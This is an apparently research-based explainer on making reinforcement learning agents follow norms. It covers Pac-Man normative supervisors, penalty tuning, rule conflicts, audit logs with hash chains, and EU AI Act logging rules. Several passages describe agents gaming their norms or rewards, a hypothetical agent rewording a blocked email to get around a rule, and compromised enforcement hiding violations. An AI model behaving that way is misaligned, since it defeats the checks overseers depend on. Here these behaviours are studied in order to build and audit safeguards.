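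Microsoft's specification requires the software to log every rollout with its input, output, violations, total penalty and duration, but training continues without warning if the logging module is missing. Penalties can be missed in a similar way. Some rule checkers do not report violations on their own, so the environment has to request them after each step. If that request fails, the environment counts no violations, and the agent may receive the bonus for a clean step.

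None of these documents reports whether agents trained this way break fewer rules. Microsoft's *Tutorial 15 — RL Training Governance* shows a violation rate of about 1.5%, but that figure is sample output illustrating a function. The best evidence for the general approach still comes from the experiments on Pac-Man and simulated robots.

### Forgetting a rule and changing it

The main objection to an outer filter is that the policy keeps preferring the forbidden action. Results from the small maze support this objection, since the agent lost more than half its games even though the filter worked perfectly. In the large maze, however, the filter did not hurt performance. How much a filter hurts performance depends on how often it has to correct the policy, which developers can count.

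Training on the overlay's verdicts has a weakness too, because the policy also learns from the overlay's mistakes. For example, the gap described earlier lets Pac-Man earn 200 points for eating a ghost, with no penalty, when the two reach a power pellet together. The combined method ate only one ghost in the small maze, and it did so through this gap. The agent had therefore not learned to exploit the gap, though a more capable agent might.

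A policy can also forget a rule it has learned, since neural networks often lose earlier learning when they train on something new, and a compliant policy produces few new violations to learn from. None of the experiments described here went on to train a compliant policy for another task, so they do not show how quickly this would happen. If the overlay stays on, it blocks the violations it detects, and a rise in corrections is a sign that the policy may be forgetting the rule.

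Another way to stop further training from eroding a limit is to enforce the limit during learning. In *Selection as Power* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026), a system learns which of several agents should handle each task. After every update, the software moves the learned parameters back to the nearest values that satisfy fixed limits, such as a maximum share of tasks for any one agent. In simulated financial scenarios, the system without limits ended up always choosing the same agent, and the limits prevented this. The method only works for rules that can be translated into limits on the parameters, which is a problem for a neural network that plays Pac-Man because no particular set of parameter values corresponds to eating ghosts.

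An outer filter has its clearest advantage when a rule changes. Neufeld added a permission to eat the blue ghost in the large maze. The policy trained only on the score, with the supervisor switched on, ate 0.83 blue ghosts per game and no orange ones. The agent trained with penalties had to learn again under the new rule, and it still avoided both ghosts. The features it used to estimate Q-values counted nearby ghosts without distinguishing colour. After Neufeld split the count by colour, the retrained agent ate 0.81 blue ghosts per game, but it also ate 20 forbidden orange ones in 1000 games.

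Keeping the filter on does not solve this problem. It can enforce a stricter rule at the next step, whatever the policy has learned. But if someone relaxes a rule, a policy trained to avoid ghosts will keep avoiding them, because the filter can only block actions.

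## What happens when rules conflict or none can be obeyed?

In most of the tests so far, Pac-Man had only one ban to obey, and he could not always obey it. A norm base with several rules can cause him other difficulties.

Sometimes every available action breaks a rule, as in the corridor between two scared ghosts. Neufeld calls this a normative deadlock.

Two rules can require opposite things. Speeding is forbidden, but a driver with a dying child in the car ought to speed. A Pac-Man agent faces the same kind of conflict if it is forbidden to eat ghosts but must eat any orange ghost in range. Rules can also conflict indirectly, as when you ought to be at work and at your mother's birthday party at the same time.

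Some duties, such as stopping for a turn after eating a ghost, arise only when the agent breaks another rule. These are the contrary-to-duty obligations, or fallback duties, described earlier.

A direct clash is the easiest to settle, because the norm base can rank one rule above the other. Neufeld ranked the duty to eat orange ghosts above the ban on eating ghosts. Over 1000 games, Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts and won 89.3% of the time. The dissertation lists 0.034 orange ghosts eaten per game, which is probably a misprint, because the average score of 1343.5 almost equals the score when Pac-Man was allowed but not required to eat orange ghosts and ate 0.79 of them per game.

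### Scoring the lesser evil

Priorities do not help in a deadlock where one rule forbids every move. The normative supervisor then gives each action a score:

score = rules applied − rules defeated

To score an action, the supervisor adds a fact to the theory stating that the action is obligatory, then reruns the theorem prover. It ignores the prover's conclusions and uses only the log, which lists each rule as applied, defeated or discarded. A rule is applied if its conditions hold and nothing overrides it, and defeated if a fact or a stronger rule overrides it. Rules whose conditions do not hold are discarded and do not affect the score.

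Suppose Pac-Man is in an east-west corridor, with the blue ghost right next to him on the west side and the orange ghost on the east. He can go west, go east or stop. The general ban on eating ghosts produces a ban on each of these moves, so four rules matter. (The rules that work out the ghosts' positions add the same number to every score.)

To test "west", the supervisor adds the fact that going west is obligatory. Facts override defeasible rules, so this defeats the ban on going west. The general ban and the bans on going east and on stopping still apply. West scores 3 − 1 = 2, and east and stop also score 2.

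Neufeld and colleagues leave such ties to the policy, so Pac-Man takes whichever of the three actions has the highest Q-value. With the hungry policy, he will probably eat a ghost. Stopping is less bad than going west or east, because both ghosts might turn away if he stops, whereas moving either way means walking into one. The range rules are so cautious that the score is the same for a near-certain violation and a possible one.

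The same method handles fallback duties. Neufeld took a deadlock from the supervisor's saved reports, with one ghost directly east of Pac-Man and the other around a corner to the northwest. With only the ban in force, the supervisor returned every move as equally bad. Neufeld then added a duty to stop when eating a ghost. Going west or east now broke two rules and stopping broke one, so the supervisor returned only "stop".

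### Is counting a fair measure of wrong?

Neufeld takes the idea from the Mīmāṃsā school of Indian philosophy. Kumārila, a seventh-century author of the school, discussed how to resolve conflicts among the commands in the Vedas, and the school's "economy principle" prefers the norm that conflicts with the fewest others. Counting is also practical because nobody has to assign a number to each rule and anyone can check the sum.

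The problem is that the count depends on how the rules are written. Neufeld uses this to give the blue ghost extra protection by adding a second rule against eating it. In the corridor above, going west or stopping would then break two rules and going east only one. In 1000 games with the extra rule, Pac-Man ate 34 orange ghosts and 2 blue ones. He ate both blue ghosts in a dead end where he had no orange ghost to eat instead.

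The same thing can happen by accident. If a hospital's norm base has one rule against harming patients and two rules about paperwork, a robot that must break either the first rule or both of the others will harm the patient.

Adding up applied rules causes a further problem, because fallback duties can earn points. For example, an action might break two rules, trigger three fallback duties and fulfil all three. Those five rules add 3 − 2 = 1 to its score. An action that breaks one rule and triggers nothing gets −1, so the supervisor ranks the action with more violations higher. Neufeld acknowledges that there is no general proof that the highest-scoring action has the fewest violations.

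A slower version of the supervisor has such a proof. It counts only the obligations that an action leaves unfulfilled, and it runs the prover for every action at every step, while the fast version needs one run per step unless there is a deadlock. Writing the same rule twice has no effect on the slower version, because both copies state the same obligation. A designer can still double a rule's weight by inventing a new term for the required action and making that obligatory too. The hospital robot would also still cause harm rather than leave paperwork undone.

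Counting is defensible when the rules are about equally important, as with two ghosts. Otherwise someone has to decide how much each rule matters.

### Strict ranking and the car in the garage

One way to express the relative importance of norms is a strict ranking, also called a lexicographic ordering. The agent first finds the policies with the fewest expected violations of the top norm, then keeps those with the fewest expected violations of the next norm, and continues down the list until it reaches its own task, which is ranked last.

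Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler illustrate the problem with a self-driving car whose top norm is to avoid collisions. Suppose that a trip carries a one-in-a-million chance of a collision and staying in the garage carries none. The car then never leaves the garage. Its passenger's wishes and all its other norms have no influence, because they matter only between policies that tie exactly on the top norm, and exact ties are rare when chance plays a part. The Pac-Man who stayed at his starting position under the earlier ranking method had much the same problem.

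A usable self-driving car must accept some risk of breaking its most important rule to achieve other goals. Penalties allow this trade-off because an agent can weigh them against each other and against its reward.

### One automaton and one penalty per norm

In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) adapted the restraining bolt, an existing technique that rewards an agent whenever its behaviour satisfies a temporal logic formula. Their normative restraining bolt penalises the agent when it breaks a norm.

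The change matters because an agent complies with a conditional rule even when the rule does not apply. They demonstrate this with a merchant who collects wood and ore to sell at a market. A rule forbids taking wood from trees. The merchant earns 50 points for taking a resource and 100 for unloading it at the market, and the discount factor is 0.9. Suppose the merchant also earns r points for each step in which it takes no wood from a tree.

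For the rule to work, r must be worth more than the wood, which brings 50 points at once and 100 points six steps later:

r > 50 + 100 × 0.9⁶ ≈ 103

When bandits attack the merchant on its way to market, it can spend 15 steps trying in vain to escape, earning a reward r at each step for not cutting wood. The rest of the trip takes only ten steps. Finishing the trip earns more reward only if r is below about 60, so no value of r makes the merchant both obey the rule and do its job. In the experiments, agents with such rewards did get stuck in cycles. Penalizing violations instead removes the reward for waiting.

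A normative restraining bolt pairs each norm's violation formula with a penalty pᵢ. Software turns the formula into an automaton, as described earlier, and the automata run alongside the environment. The agent's reward for a step is

r′ = r − Σ pᵢ, summed over the norms whose automaton reaches "violated" in that step

The agent also needs to observe each automaton's current state. Next to a scared ghost, for example, the best move depends on whether the duty to eat one is still open. The state therefore grows from s to (q₁, …, q_N, s), where qᵢ is the state of norm i's automaton. With ten norms and three states per automaton, a table of Q-values could become 3¹⁰ = 59,049 times as large. A neural network can instead take the automaton states as 30 additional inputs.

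Separate penalties also let an agent learn fallback duties. In one test, the merchant had to avoid dangerous areas (penalty 5) and give up its goods if bandits attacked it there (penalty 120). The environment forced it through one dangerous area, where it gave up its goods. It then avoided a second one that it could have crossed to collect more resources. Avoiding the second area depended on resetting the automaton after each violation. Without the reset, the penalty for the first violation would have applied whatever the merchant did next, leaving it no reason to avoid the second area.

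The penalties of 5 and 120 came from trial and error. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan instead calculate the penalties using multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), which keeps several rewards separate. Their algorithm computes the policies that would be best under some combination of penalties and picks the one that comes first in a strict ranking. It then finds the smallest penalties that make this policy the best. For the same two norms, these were 2.9 and 67.7.

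In another test, the merchant's top norm was to reach the market before sunset, and the second was to avoid danger. The only way to the market led through a dangerous area. When the merchant had only the norm to avoid danger, it circled near its home until time ran out, but when it had both norms in ranked order, it crossed the first dangerous area and avoided the next.

The penalties here were 15.5 for missing the market and 57.5 for entering danger, even though reaching the market was the more important norm. A penalty only has to outweigh what the agent would gain by breaking the norm, and the merchant already earns points at the market. The size of a penalty is therefore a poor guide to a norm's importance.

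The algorithm's policy provably respects the ranking, but computing it took about two and a half hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory for two norms on a small map. The algorithm learns separate Q-values for each norm, so a designer can later suspend a norm by setting its weight to zero.

### Six norm bases in Pac-Man

Calculating the penalties this way would be infeasible for Pac-Man, so Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler search for good penalties by experiment. Their maze has 55 pellets, two ghosts and two power pellets, and the highest possible score is 1795. The six norm bases combine a ban on eating ghosts, a permission to eat the blue one, the "hungry" duty to eat a ghost before the score reaches 100, and the duty to stop after eating one. The hungry duty ranks above the ban when the two conflict.

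They used two learning algorithms, deep Q-learning (DQN) and PPO, which adjusts the policy directly. For each norm base, they tried 100 settings of the penalties between 50 and 5000, using whichever algorithm had done better in preliminary runs. They trained five policies for each setting and had each policy play 1000 games. Because the best result out of 100 is partly luck, they then retested the winning penalties by training 20 new policies with each algorithm and having every policy play 10,000 games.

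| Rules in force | Algorithm | Games in which the hungry duty was broken | Forbidden ghosts eaten per game | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (violations counted anyway) | DQN | 64.7% | 3.71 | 84.2% |
| None (violations counted anyway) | PPO | 72.7% | 3.64 | 85.2% |
| Ban | DQN | – | 0.009 | 93.1% |
| Ban | PPO | – | 0.005 | 89.2% |
| Ban, blue ghost allowed | DQN | – | 0.053 | 89.9% |
| Ban, blue ghost allowed | PPO | – | 0.024 | 87.7% |
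| Hungry | DQN | 12.1% | – | 82.4% |
| Hungry | PPO | 5.6% | – | 83.2% |
| Hungry and ban | DQN | 40.6% | 0.093 | 18.1% |
| Hungry and ban | PPO | 3.6% | 1.03 | 81.7% |
| Hungry and ban, blue ghost allowed | DQN | 17.3% | 0.206 | 89.4% |
| Hungry and ban, blue ghost allowed | PPO | 4.8% | 0.400 | 86.4% |
| Hungry, ban and duty to stop | DQN | 11.9% | 0.860 | 77.4% |
| Hungry, ban and duty to stop | PPO | 3.3% | 1.10 | 90.0% |

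Under the ban alone, ghosts eaten fell from about 3.7 per game to fewer than one in a hundred games. The search had settled on a penalty of 1637 points for eating a ghost worth 200. The average score fell by more than 600 points, about the loss expected from eating nearly four fewer ghosts a game. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler note that the normative supervisor let through more violations, 0.02 to 0.04 per game, in a larger maze where ghosts are easier to avoid.

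Permissions worked less well with PPO. When the rules allowed eating the blue ghost, PPO agents ate only 0.73 blue ghosts per game, compared with 1.82 without any rules. They probably had trouble telling the two ghosts apart and avoided both.

The PPO and DQN agents differed most strikingly when the hungry duty conflicted with the ban. The PPO agents ate about one ghost per game and rarely missed the deadline, as the ranking requires. The DQN agents mostly obeyed the ban but lost four games out of five. About half of their games ended before the deadline, which does not count as breaking the duty.

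Alcaraz uses the term "norm avoidance" for agents that game their norms, and compares it to reward hacking, where an agent earns reward in ways the designer did not intend. The DQN agents may have learned something similar, or they may have failed to find a good policy. PPO and DQN agents trained with the same penalties, which the search had chosen for PPO, so the penalties alone did not determine how the agents resolved the conflict.

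The DQN agents always obeyed the fallback duty to stop after eating a ghost, and the PPO agents failed to do so about three times in 1000 games.

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler also trained DQN agents on images of the game. These agents learned the ban and the hungry duty separately, but not together. Eating a ghost brings an immediate penalty under the ban, but the penalty for missing the deadline arrives long after the agent should have eaten one, so the agent struggles to connect the late penalty with its cause. The labels that drive the automata still came from the game's software, not from the images.

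### How much of one norm is worth how much of another?

To choose among 100 penalty settings, the search needs a rating for each resulting policy. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler use this one:

rating = average score / highest possible score + Σ b^w(i) · (1 − violationsᵢ / most possible violationsᵢ)

Here w(i) is the rank of norm i, where 1 is the least important and two norms may share a rank. The number b, at least 1, determines how strict the ranking is. At b = 1, all the norms and the score count equally. When b exceeds some value that depends on the problem, the rating reproduces the strict ranking.

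With a single norm, the car in the garage scores 1 + b(1 − 0.000001) for a trip and b for staying at home. It drives as long as b is below one million, so b is in effect the number of completed trips that are worth one collision.

Each norm weighs b times as much as the norm ranked just below it. In the search b was 10, so with the hungry duty ranked above the ban, the duty had a weight of 100 and the ban a weight of 10. If a game allows at most two forbidden ghosts, one more missed deadline in 100 games cancels out 20 fewer forbidden ghosts.

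They tested how the choice of b affects the norm base that combines the hungry duty with the ban and the permission to eat the blue ghost. Raising b made the agent only slightly better at fulfilling the duty but much worse at keeping the ban. The search also adds some noise. When they retested a second set of penalties for these norms with DQN, the agents missed the deadline in 7.8% of games instead of 17.3% and ate a quarter as many forbidden ghosts, but their average score was slightly lower.

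The search can find penalties, but whoever deploys the agent has to supply b and the order of the norms. For a car or a hospital robot, that is a moral decision that affects people who had no part in it. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler can recompute the rating for any b from the search results without training again, so the people responsible could see how many missed deadlines and forbidden ghosts eaten each value would lead to before choosing one. Software can also learn priorities from a human judge's decisions in individual cases, but then nobody has to write down how the norms trade off against each other.

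## What must be recorded to trace a decision?

In a deadlock, when every available action would break a rule, the normative supervisor lets Pac-Man break one. To check later whether a compliant action was available, a reviewer needs the overlay's record of that step.

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe a more realistic case in *Auditable Agents*. A company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service and sends an email. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. The company has to find out what happened, whether the agent complied with the rules, and who or what was responsible. Nian and colleagues believe that companies cannot answer these questions with confidence for most current agent systems.

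To trace a decision made under an overlay, an investigator needs to know what the agent observed, which action its policy selected, which action it took, which rules blocked or changed the selected action, which versions of the policy and the rules were running, and who had approved those versions.

### The record for one step

Take the corridor from the previous section, where Pac-Man is trapped between the two scared ghosts and every action breaks the ban on eating them. A full decision record for this step could look like this (the values are invented):

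| Field | Entry | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Run and step | Game 418, step 96 | Places the record in the trace |
| Time | 3 November 2026, 14:02:07.318 UTC | Matches the record with other logs |
| Policy checkpoint | "Hungry" policy after 250 training games | Identifies the exact policy |
| Norm base | Version 3 | Identifies the rules in force |
| Other software | Labelling function 2, supervisor 5 | Identifies the code that applied the rules |
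| State | Pac-Man (7, 5), blue ghost (6, 5), orange ghost (8, 5), ghosts scared for 11 more steps | What the game reported |
| Labelled facts | Both ghosts scared; blue in range to the west, orange in range to the east, both in range if he stops | What the overlay made of it |
| Possible actions with Q-values | West 285, east 262, stop 205 | What the policy preferred |
| Choice without the overlay | West | Shows whether the overlay changed anything |
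| Ordinary check | Applied: ban on eating ghosts, bans on west, east and stop. Permitted actions: none | Shows that this was a deadlock |
| Lesser-evil test | West, east and stop: 3 rules applied, 1 defeated, score 2 each | Shows how the supervisor ranked the violations |
| Actions passed to the policy | West, east, stop, all marked as violations | The overlay's decision |
| Action executed | West | What happened |
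| Random seed | 20417 for the ghosts' moves; no random exploration | Needed to rerun the step |
| Result | Blue ghost eaten, reward 199 | The consequence |
| Human approval | This step: none required. Norm base 3: reviewer 12 | Who was responsible for what |
| Hashes | Hash of the previous record, hash of this one | Reveals later changes |

The state and the labelled facts need separate fields because the labelling function can be wrong. In the rule gap described earlier, Pac-Man and a normal ghost enter a power pellet's cell together. The ghost is labelled "not scared" at that step, so judging by the labels alone, the supervisor made no mistake. But the positions in the state show that the ghost was about to become edible.

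The record also needs a field for the action the agent would have chosen without the overlay. A supervisor that removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses never receives a proposed action, so it can't log one unless it also obtains the Q-values of the forbidden actions. Without those values, nobody can count how often the overlay changes the agent's choice. In the corridor it changed nothing, since Pac-Man would have gone west anyway.

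The ban on going west applied in the ordinary check and was defeated only in the lesser-evil test, where the supervisor adds the made-up fact that going west is obligatory. A log that lists only "ban on west: defeated" would wrongly suggest that an exception had allowed the move.

The supervisor by Neufeld and colleagues keeps a simpler record, a timestamped file with the game state for each violation. These files were enough to suggest a new rule, but they don't show how Pac-Man reached that state. To find the last step at which he could have avoided the corridor, an investigator also needs the uneventful records before the violation. Recording every step takes little storage in this case, about 300 megabytes for 1000 games of 150 steps at two kilobytes a record.

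The overlay should save the record up to the chosen action before Pac-Man moves, and add the result afterwards. Otherwise, a crash during the move could erase the evidence of what caused it.

### One missing field can make a rule uncheckable

An auditor who checks a log against a rule can reach one of three verdicts: the agent complied, the agent broke the rule, or the log does not settle the matter. Nian and colleagues prove that if the rule depends on a certain field, and that field is missing from every step that could bear on the verdict, the rule is undecidable, no matter how many events the log contains.

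The log's format determines which rules an auditor can check. If a rule protects only the blue ghost and the Pac-Man log records "ghost eaten" without the ghost's colour, an auditor cannot tell whether Pac-Man broke the rule, however many such records there are. Whoever adds a rule to the norm base therefore has to check that the log has the fields for it.

Nian and colleagues distinguish between how many of an agent's actions a log records and how much it records about each one. A log can include every database query an agent made and still be nearly useless if it omits the search terms and the data returned.

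An auditor also needs the steps between the database query and the final email. In the email example, a rule might block the agent's first message, and the agent might then reword it and get a person's approval on the second attempt. A log with only the query and the final email would make it look as if nothing had been blocked. If the log includes the steps in between, the auditor can ask whether the agent reworded the message to get around the rule, and whether the person who approved it knew about the first attempt.

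A gap in a log is ambiguous, because a missing approval may mean that nobody approved the action or that nobody logged the approval. Nian and colleagues suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase, but treat the problem as unsolved. The Pac-Man record covers the simplest case with the entry "none required" instead of a blank field.

Responsibility often runs through a chain. One agent may hand a task to another, which uses an outside add-on that calls a service returning private data. A log of only the last call identifies the program that made it, but not who started the task or chose the add-on. The chain is short in Pac-Man, where nobody approved the move west, but reviewer 12 approved a norm base with no rule for this deadlock.

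Nian and colleagues also found 617 security problems in six prominent open-source agent projects, which they take as a sign that even the basic conditions for reliable records are often missing. This evidence is indirect, since a security flaw does not necessarily mean the logs are bad. None of the existing approaches they surveyed met all their conditions for an audit, and only two protected records against undetected changes.

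Checking each action before it runs and writing a protected record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. That is negligible for an agent that waits seconds for a language model, but it would take up half of each frame in a game running at 60 frames a second. The median also does not show how long the slowest checks take. In other experiments, Nian and colleagues partly recovered who was responsible without the usual logs. Partial recovery may help an investigation but is a poor substitute for keeping the log.

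### How a hash chain reveals changes

A log that anyone can edit is weak evidence. The usual protection is a hash, a short number that is computed from a piece of data and changes if the data changes. In a hash chain, each record's hash also depends on the previous record's hash.

In a toy hash chain, each record is a number, and its hash is the last three digits of 7 × (previous hash) + (record). The first record uses 0 as the previous hash.

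| Record | Content | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 214 | 7 × 0 + 214 = 214 | 214 |
| 2 | 305 | 7 × 214 + 305 = 1803 | 803 |
| 3 | 118 | 7 × 803 + 118 = 5739 | 739 |

If someone changes record 2 from 305 to 306, its hash should be 804, but the log still has 803, so the change is visible. If the forger also corrects that hash, record 3's hash is wrong, because it should now be 746.

It is easy to change the input without changing the toy function's hash. For example, replacing 305 with 1305 leaves the hash at 803. With a real hash function such as SHA-256, finding such a replacement is not feasible in practice.

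A forger who can rewrite the entire log can recalculate every hash after the change, producing a valid chain that ends in 746. Only someone who kept the original final hash, 739, can detect the forgery. The forger could also delete record 3, which leaves a valid chain ending in 803. The operator therefore has to send the latest hash regularly to someone outside the system, or sign it with a key the forger does not have.

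Nian and colleagues rank the protection of log entries on a four-level scale. At the lowest level, anyone can change entries without detection. The second level prevents anyone from deleting or reordering entries, the third uses hash chains, and the fourth uses signed entries, which an outsider can verify without trusting the system that produced them.

A signed chain shows only that its records have not changed since the recorder wrote them. If a faulty labelling function records a scared ghost as "not scared", the chain preserves the error. A dishonest recorder can also sign false entries, and the signature proves only which key signed them.

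A chain also cannot reveal an event that was never recorded in it. In Pac-Man, every step produces a record, so an omission would leave a gap in the step numbers. If an agent sends emails at irregular times, a missing record would leave no such gap. Under Microsoft's draft specification for Agent Lightning, the training software described earlier, the component that exports audit logs skips any entry it cannot convert, without reporting an error. The specification also limits the inputs and results of each tool call to 1000 characters. Hashing the exported log would protect only the data that remained.

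The remedy is to compare the overlay's record with a separate one. The game's own count of eaten ghosts should match the overlay's count of violations. Microsoft's specification recommends a similar comparison because compromised enforcement software could hide violations and even earn the agent the bonus for a clean run. But the audit log it recommends using is part of Agent OS, as is the enforcement software, so an attacker who controls Agent OS might be able to alter both.

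### Records from training

The record of the corridor shows that the policy gave going west the highest Q-value, 285. To find out where that value came from, an investigator has to trace the checkpoint to the training run that produced it. The training log therefore needs the same version numbers as the decision record, plus the starting checkpoint, the learning algorithm and its settings, and all the random seeds.

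The log also needs the exact version of the reward, including its settings. Microsoft's format stores three numbers for each attempt at a task: the reward before penalties, the penalty and the final reward. If the reward before penalties is 10 and the penalty is −1, the final reward is 9 in the default mode but 5 in the alternative mode described earlier, so a reader can't explain the final reward without knowing the settings.

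Microsoft's violation records contain the name of the broken rule, a description, the severity, the time, the penalty and whether the software blocked the action. The required fields do not include the version of the rule, the policy checkpoint or the random seed. The label on each exported entry consists of a prefix and the agent's identifier, so all runs by the same agent share one label unless a developer adds something to tell them apart.

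The log should list penalties separately for each norm, because an agent can reach the same total penalty by breaking different norms. It should also show which action the learning algorithm credited when the overlay replaced the agent's choice, since that affects what the policy learned.

When people label behaviour as acceptable or not, the log should keep each person's label, a code identifying that person, what they were shown, and the instructions in force at the time. Storing only the majority verdict hides which cases were disputed, and an auditor would most want to look at those.

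Finally, the log should contain full runs as well as scores. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a handbook on training language models with small computing budgets, reports a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, so someone watching only the reward would have thought the training was going well. In such a case, Verma first looks at the parts of the reward and at the model's behaviour. Verma also found that a ranking based on 36 test samples changed when the test grew to 500.

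Records of full runs would also show how games ended for the Pac-Man agents that often lost before the hungry duty's deadline, and whether Pac-Man had tried to survive.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for AI systems according to their risk. Its high-risk category covers listed uses, such as screening job applicants, and AI in products that are already subject to safety law.

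The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The logs must capture events that help identify risks and substantial modifications of the system, and that help monitor it after its release and while it is in use. The article does not mention candidate actions, rules applied or software versions, though it is hard to see how a log could help identify a modification without some version number.

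The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. The article does not require logs to identify a human decision-maker in any other case.

The company that supplies the system must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise, according to Springlex's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs* (2024). The same minimum applies to organisations that use the system, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Importers must keep the instructions for use and any safety certificate for ten years. If an injury comes to light after seven months, these documents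 will still exist, but the logs of what the system did may have been deleted.

Article 14 of the Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by overriding the output and stopping the system. Under the text reproduced by Osborne Clarke, users of these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Users must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it may present a risk, and report serious incidents immediately. An overlay that records interventions would help to show that this oversight took place.

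None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, partly because the technical standards companies need in order to comply were late. It postponed the rules for listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. It left the articles on logging, log retention and human oversight unchanged.

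A supplier that has lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the market before the deadline can keep selling the same model after it without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. It is unclear whether editing a norm base would count as a significant change. If it did, suppliers of older systems would have a reason to leave bad rules in place.

Robots will largely fall under different rules, because the amendment moves machinery out of the Act's main requirements. The European Commission must write equivalent requirements, including those on logs and human oversight, into the EU's machinery law by August 2028. For other regulated products, it can limit the Act's logging duties where existing safety law already gives the same protection.

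The EU's AI Office has stronger powers over some systems, mainly those where one company built both the general-purpose model and the product based on it. It can order the company to keep all data and documents needed to check compliance. Such an order could preserve logs beyond six months, but only those that still exist when the company receives it.

The Act leaves details such as the format of logs to technical standards. Companies that follow the official European standards can presume they comply with the requirements those standards cover. Until one of these standards covers logging, each supplier has to decide which events and fields are enough.

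## Does a complete record explain the policy?

When the normative supervisor stops Pac-Man from moving north towards a scared ghost, the proof shows why the supervisor removed that move, but the record does not show why the policy ranked it first.

The record's only information about the policy's preference is a Q-value of 310. If a neural network produced that value, it came from thousands of learned numbers, none of them labelled "ghost" or "200 points". The log can store the value and identify the network, but neither explains why the policy has that preference.

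### Six tests of a complete record

In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, Liu (2026) kept very thorough records of simple agents and tested what could be learned from the records. Liu trained eight neural networks on each of two standard control tasks, each from a different random seed. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright and earns a point per step, up to 500. In Acrobot, it has to swing up a two-part arm and loses a point per step, up to 500.

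Liu then turned each agent's training log into a set of rules:

1. CartPole has four measurements, such as the pole's angle. Liu divided each into four ranges, which gives 4⁴ = 256 cells. Acrobot has six measurements and 4,096 cells. All agents shared the same ranges, because otherwise the same cell could mean different positions for different agents.
2. For each cell, software counted how often the agent took each action.
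3. If the agent took one action at least eight times and at least 70% of the time, the software stored a rule, such as "in this cell, push left".

These extracted rules describe what an agent does, while norms state what it ought to do.

A hash chain protected the logs, and Liu also checked them by replay. The software restarts the environment from the recorded random seed, feeds in the recorded actions, and compares every resulting state and reward with the log. Replay can expose a forger who changes a reward and recalculates all the hashes, because the environment will still return the original reward. But the environment has to be one that can run again, so replay works for a simulator but not for a hospital. Replay also takes the recorded actions as given, so to check that a particular network chose them, an auditor would have to load the saved network and give it the recorded states.

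Liu treats auditability as six separate tests and warns against averaging them into one score. These are the results for CartPole:

| Test | What it checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trace integrity | Whether the log is unaltered and replay reproduces every step | Passed, with 1.1 million steps replayed |
| Lossless coding | Whether the compressed log can be restored exactly | Passed, but the files were about 8% larger than with ordinary compression |
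| Rule coverage | How often an agent's rules apply in new games | About 48% of steps |
| Behavioural agreement | Whether two agents choose the same action in new states | 51.4% of states |
| Composition quality | How well a policy assembled from all eight rule sets plays | 206 points on average, while four of the eight agents scored 500 |
| Value-model reliability | Whether separately fitted estimates of each action's value are good enough to act on | Failed, with a policy based on them scoring 9 points |

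### Similar rules, different behaviour

Liu's central result concerns behavioural agreement. Liu compared rule sets with the Jaccard index, the number of rules two sets share divided by the number of distinct rules across both. It is 0 if the sets share no rules and 1 if they are identical. The two CartPole agents that Liu examined most closely shared 77 of about 133 distinct rules, an index of 0.58. Whenever both agents had a rule for the same cell, the rules agreed. The average index over all 28 pairs of agents was 0.56.

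Liu then compared the two agents' choices in 10,000 new states, half from each agent's games. The agents chose the same action in 51.4% of states, about as often as two coin tosses match.

The agents kept to different parts of the state space. In its own games, each pushed left and right about equally often. In states from the weaker agent's games, the stronger one pushed left 4,994 times out of 5,000, and in states from the stronger agent's games, the weaker one always pushed right. An agent that always pushes the same way will agree about half the time with one that alternates. The coarse cells may also have contributed to the disagreement, since two agents can share a rule for a cell and still differ at most positions inside it. Cells where an agent alternates have no rule, because neither action reaches 70%.

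Liu measured agreement for only one pair of agents, one that scored 500 and the worst of the eight, which scored 131. Agents of such different skill would be expected to act differently. The result proves that similar rule sets do not guarantee similar behaviour, but it does not show how often agents with similar rule sets behave differently. The study has a single author, and its evidence comes from two toy tasks, one way of dividing states into cells, and one hardware and software setup.

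The Acrobot results also show that extracted rules describe an agent under the conditions in which it was logged. Every agent scored −500, the worst possible. Liu combined their rules into one policy that followed the most consistent matching rule in each state. It scored −443, while picking a matching rule at random scored −187. The rules came from training, when agents choose partly at random, but the tests used each network's most probable action. After Liu extracted the rules again from the most probable actions, the combined policy scored −142 and random picking scored −234.

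Liu also tried forcing agents to follow their own extracted rules during training. On CartPole, the average score fell from 327 to 272, and all four agents that had reached 500 without the constraint got worse. The rules covered 76% of the agents' steps, compared with 48% without the constraint, but matched the networks' own choices in only 68% of the covered steps, compared with 89%. About 68% of the observations behind the final rules came from steps where a rule had determined the action, and no agent dropped a rule. A team that copies extracted rules into a norm base could create the same loop, in which enforcing the rules produces the data that supports them.

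### Copying a network into a decision tree

A decision tree is a more compact description than a long list of cells. It tests a series of conditions, such as whether the ball is left of the paddle, and ends in an action. The best-known method for extracting one from a policy is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. VIPER first runs the policy network, records which action it takes in each state, and trains a tree to predict those actions. Then it runs the tree, records the action the network would have taken in each state the tree reached, and trains a new tree on all the data. After many rounds it keeps the best tree.

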